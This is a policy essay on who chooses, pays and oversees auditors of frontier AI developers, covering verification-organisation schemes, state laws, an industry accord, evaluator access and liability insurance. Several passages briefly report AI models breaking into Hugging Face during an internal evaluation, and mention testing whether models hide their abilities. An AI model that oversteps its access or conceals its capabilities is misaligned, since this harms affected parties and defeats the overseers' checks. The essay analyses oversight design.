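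The usual remedies work less well when there are so few developers. A rule like the US vaccine committee's, which extended recusal to competing products, would bar a former OpenAI employee who still held shares from judging models by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, leaving that person very little to do. Selling the shares would solve the problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held in the summer of 2026, and private shares are hard to sell at short notice. A stock market listing would make it easier to insist on a sale.

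Future jobs may influence evaluators more than old shares do. An evaluator on a government salary can expect a large pay rise by moving to a developer, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict rules that stop people from using it as a route to a job at a frontier company. A long ban on moving to a developer could put off good applicants unless the pay made up for it. Training new people would also take years, while the companies expect to launch the Authority within months.

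In the meantime, a board could have company engineers explain how a model works and help build testing tools, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, while people without current industry ties run the tests and vote. The board could also pay a few full-time specialists well instead of relying on part-time advisers who earn most of their income elsewhere. Industry money would be the quickest way to pay them, provided the companies committed it for several years and had no say in whom the board hired.

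## Who chooses and pays the auditors of advanced AI

A government that wants outside checks on frontier developers can approve private auditors and have developers hire them, instead of setting up its own board. Several US states and members of Congress favour this approach. The developer would usually choose and pay its auditor, much as manufacturers did with the bodies that certified Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation.

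### How an IVO scheme works

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to certify AI developers. The most detailed plan is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) fills in some of the detail. The scheme has five steps:

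1. Congress sets the outcome. A developer's safeguards must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it contributes to an incident, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
2. Would-be verifiers apply for a licence to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They submit their proposed tests and their staff's qualifications, and must show that they are independent of the AI industry.
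3. Each very large developer hires an IVO. A company falls into this group if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.
4. The IVO examines the developer's safeguards, with access to unredacted records at any time, and recommends corrections. If it decides that a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.
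5. The Under Secretary revokes the licence of an IVO that departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or verifies models with inadequate safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to take part. A voluntary scheme has to give them an incentive, usually help in defending lawsuits. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certification would help a company defend a lawsuit but would not fully shield it, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

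The federal standard leaves an IVO a lot of discretion. Weighing a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster is more like an FDA committee's work than like measuring smoke from a chimney. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, so it would be hard to prove that a lenient one had favoured its client.

### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to its safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

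The Institute for Law and AI opposes letting developers choose their verifiers, but it summarises the case for the idea fairly. Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and a rule written in advance may be out of date before it takes effect. Private verifiers would be more familiar with the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

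The strongest argument is about speed. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Under the bill, an organisation whose methods become obsolete can lose its licence. Congress would find it much harder to keep a list of required tests up to date.

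The argument about expertise is weaker, because the government still needs expertise to judge whether verification is good. The Under Secretary must decide whether an applicant's whole plan is adequate, and may form expert panels to help. If the Commerce Department cannot attract people who can test a frontier model, it may also struggle to tell a good plan from one that only looks good.

Competition among IVOs could help if developers want a rigorous audit that finds flaws before criminals do, but it could do harm if they want a quick certificate. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and a company could try each in turn, a borderline developer could keep applying until one approved it, like the applicant with five certifiers in the earlier example. Ball's comparison with banking has the same weakness, since some banks also shop for a lenient supervisor.

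Supporters rely on the licence to prevent this. Fathom argues that the power to revoke it when a verifier's work does not hold up will keep verifiers honest. The FRONTIER Act has an unusually good revocation rule. A verifier faces revocation if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Verifiers can therefore protect themselves by reporting problems in writing. Boeing's delegated reviewers had no comparable reason to tell the FAA about the simulator result.

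For rare disasters, however, the threat is small unless the government checks the IVO's work beforehand. If passing a doubtful developer adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would end an IVO's $50 million business, the expected cost of leniency is only $50,000, which the risk of losing a large client could easily outweigh. Unannounced government retests would deter leniency far more than a heavier penalty after a catastrophe.

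### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first state to make frontier developers hire an auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety act on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but neither required an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish summaries of the audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result, according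 to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

These rules exclude the most obvious abuses, such as an auditor who owns a stake in the client or earns a bonus for a clean report. But an auditor on a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. The Gujarat trial took the choice of auditor and control over the fee away from the factory, while the Illinois act leaves both with the developer. A compliance audit also covers less than an IVO's assessment, because it can show that a developer did what the act required without showing that its models are safe enough.

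### What happened to California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). CIO Dive also reported the signing. The Institute for Law and AI wrote that the bill had failed, possibly because a Senate committee held it in May 2025. Senators revived it the following January, and the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to six on 30 August.

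The law that passed gives developers much less legal protection than the bill the Institute criticised. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a certified developer a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final text, published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO.

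By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the amount does not depend on the findings. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to designate or remove an IVO.

Lawmakers also changed who would have a say in the standards. In June the bill gave that role to a seven-member commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Its members were to be representatives of one large and one small AI business, an academic, someone from civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The final law replaced the commission with working groups, which must include engineers from competing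 AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency is to consult consumer and labour organisations "as appropriate", so they lost their guaranteed seats while AI companies kept a guaranteed place in the discussion. The working groups only advise, which limits the damage, but organisations that cannot afford to follow a technical process for months may have little influence on it.

### California's register of auditors

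Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of an AI system's compliance with California law without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules that registered auditors must follow:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
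- They may not audit systems or controls that they designed, built or ran for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer they audited for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this restriction, so auditors can apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. This was a significant concession because developers can pay much more.

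Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's code. Accountants have long had detailed rules on independence, so the exemption is not necessarily a loophole. But complaints against them go to the accountancy board, which may know little about AI. The state can remove other auditors from the register after giving them notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

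The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, a technology group, objected in 2025 that the bill was premature because comprehensive standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers later postponed the start from 2027 to 2029. The delay partly addresses the objection, but a register alone will not train auditors.

| Measure | Must developers hire a checker? | Who chooses the checker | Who can remove the checker |
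|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs if it is very large | Under Secretary of Commerce, for IVOs |
| Illinois act | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | No licensing scheme |
| Connecticut pilot | No | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The consumer-protection department approves IVOs |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | Government Operations Agency |
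| California AB 1405 | No | The developer, from registered auditors | Government Operations Agency, except for accountants |

The FRONTIER Act could make part of this table obsolete. It would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk audit duties on developers, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois act among the laws this is meant to address. In exchange, the bill would require developers below the top tier to get an annual federal compliance audit, again from a firm with no financial interest in them. GAO would report each year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry. As of September, the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

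### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord in September 2026. It describes four layers of checking: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the Accord contains no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no role for the government in choosing them and no duty to publish what they find. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant, keep an unfavourable report private and still claim to have kept its promise.

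The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that letting AI developers choose their own auditors, without government licensing, avoids the usual problems of licensing and leaves room to adapt as AI changes. Auditors would still examine the companies' claims, and their work could later help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Because the companies' promises are public, the FTC might also be able to punish a company that breaks them.

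Cato has a point about licensing, which would give the administration another means of pressure on developers and evaluators. Stigler's licensed trades also show how an industry can use licensing to keep out competitors. However, the argument that auditors will supply public assurance assumes that they are independent, which the Accord leaves open. The FTC would also struggle to prove a breach of a promise to have "robust" controls. Cato asks who would decide what counts as robust, and worries that such vague terms would let the executive impose sanctions with little justification. It adds that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

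A short addition to the Accord would answer much of the criticism without creating a licence. Companies could promise to publish each auditor's name, fee, other business with the company and main conclusions. Publishing the fee does not remove the conflict of interest, but insurers, customers and courts could give less weight to a report from a firm that depended financially on its client.

### How evaluators get money and access

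AI evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. CNBC (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round.

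METR took no payment from OpenAI for helping to investigate how the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Refusing payment removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on the company for access to its models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produced before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and they approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

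This was unusually deep access, and companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and security details. But a company could also use the same approval to hide an embarrassing finding, and readers of the public report can't tell whether it did. OpenAI reports that it has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with outside teams applying their own methods. Even when evaluators choose their own methods, they may still depend on the company for the time and information they need to apply them.

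Anthropic has proposed stricter terms, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. A developer would have to give its evaluator an unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and answer reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish a review, including its view of whether the public version of the report left out anything important. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. If a law adopted these terms, a company could no longer offer access in exchange for a gentler report. MINT Research notes that in Europe, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

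AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum can help a small evaluator refuse a bad contract, because the developer is less likely to find a respected rival who will accept the same terms. It does not help if the developer hires an evaluator outside the group.

Proper testing is also expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of a model's ability to exploit serious software flaws would require buying information about unpublished flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A frontier company dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could search the open internet for such flaws instead. An evaluator without its own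 money may have to run the cheaper test or none, even if it knows the cheaper test is worse.

Some evaluators want models to be tested during training. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. The Hugging Face break-in supports their view, since the models involved did the damage during an internal evaluation, and an audit a week before launch would have come too late.

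### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic has since announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

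Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic defended this as a response to urgent need and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. METR and other nonprofits were discussing with Anthropic how they might try out parts of the embedded role using their own funds.

An embedded evaluator can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as a test that engineers quietly stopped running, but working closely with the people under review can make it harder to stay independent. The FAA's delegated reviewers at Boeing had the same advantage and problem, although Boeing also set their pay, whereas Faculty's staff work for another firm. A large consultancy may have other dealings with a developer that are worth far more than the audit, so disclosure should cover all its dealings with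 that developer.

In October, weeks after making its version of the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, CNBC reported.

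The public evidence does not show who is right, and the two accounts may overlap, since an employee who sends an evaluator a confidential document may be both breaking company policy and exposing a safety problem. Either way, the dispute could make other staff more cautious about talking to evaluators, who depend on them to learn what to look for. A contract could reduce this risk by naming the people and documents an evaluator may consult without asking managers first, and by protecting employees who answer truthfully. The whistleblower clause in AB 1405 would not have helped, because it protects the auditor's employees and not the developer's.

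### Limits on auditors' shares and careers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the fullest set of independence rules: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would gain from a larger audit market. Their interest in that market is a reason to examine the case for compulsory audits carefully, but it hardly undermines the proposal for cooling-off periods, which would restrict their own careers.

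Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to deal with. One option is to ban whoever leads an audit from owning shares in the developer, and let the rest of the team keep theirs if they disclose them. The leader's conflict matters most because the leader signs the conclusions, and the team could still include a former employee who cannot yet sell private shares. But a junior tester may decide which odd results to look at again, and disclosing shares would not make that decision less biased. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure worked mainly by persuading people to give up a conflict. It therefore makes sense to allow disclosure only for people who can't sell, and to keep them out of decisions about what to report. The rule should also cover shares in rival developers, whose owners could gain from a harsh finding.

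A rule on shares cannot stop a company from hiding evidence from an honest auditor. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading developers in the near term. Arconic deceived a certifier that relied on the documents it received, and a company could deceive an AI auditor at the lower levels in the same way.

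### Assigning auditors and pooling the money

A regulator could go further and take the choice of evaluator away from developers, as the Gujarat trial did with factories. It could license evaluators, randomly assign one to each developer for several years, and pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers. Random assignment would limit the government's influence as well as the developer's, because an official who wanted a particular result could not choose the evaluator.

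Money is not the main obstacle. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold would have spent $10 billion on AI development over three years. A 0.7% levy on that spending would raise $70 million, about as much as METR's recent commitments.

Finding enough evaluators would be much harder. If only two organisations can test whether a model is hiding its abilities, a random draw does little to make them independent of the developers, who will work with both repeatedly. A draw could also assign a biological-weapons specialist to a cyber security evaluation. The FRONTIER Act lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, which could solve this mismatch if subcontractors had to meet the same independence rules. Developers would object that more outsiders would learn their secrets, though a single assigned auditor need not see more than one the developer had hired.

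Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but the board checks a sample of the work. An AI version could start sooner than central assignment because it would not disrupt existing contracts. Its effect alone is uncertain because the Gujarat trial did not test repeat checks separately.

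### Making insurers bear the loss

The Institute for Law and AI would replace the certificate with compulsory liability insurance. The developer would still pay the insurer, and might still choose it, but an insurer that underestimated the developer's risk would have to pay the victims, whereas an auditor that wrongly passes a developer loses at most its reputation and its licence. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect carefully, charge reckless developers more and refuse the worst. Insurers would probably hire the same evaluators as everyone else, but those evaluators would then have a client that wanted accurate findings.

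This should work well for accidents that happen often enough to leave a record, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. Rare catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose one insurer thinks a developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. The first would have to charge at least $100 million a year and the second at least $10 million, so the developer would buy the cheaper policy. Ten years without a disaster would barely help to show which insurer was right, because the probability of that is about 90% under the first estimate and 99% under the second.

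Pooling experience across companies does not help much. If six developers went five years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk for each could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Earthquake and hurricane insurers also face rare events, and they supplement scarce data with physical models. AI insurers could use test results and near misses in a similar way, but a new model may behave quite differently from the one that produced the data.

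Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to reduce the damage from very large accidents. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion gains nothing from a safeguard that would reduce a $100 billion disaster to a $2 billion one, because it pays $1 billion either way. Raising the limit helps only if the insurer has the capital to pay. Insurers normally protect themselves by covering many unrelated customers, but there are few frontier developers, and a single method of attack might work on several of their models at once.

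Some insurers already seem reluctant to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. Specialist cover may still be available when ordinary business insurance excludes AI risks, but such exclusions suggest that insurers do not yet trust their own estimates.

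US law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance, making all of them contribute if one has an accident that exceeds its coverage, and capping their total liability. If AI developers shared liability in this way, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But neither insurers nor developers would pay for damage above the cap, so a government that wanted to prevent the worst accidents would still need inspectors to examine the models and the power to stop them.
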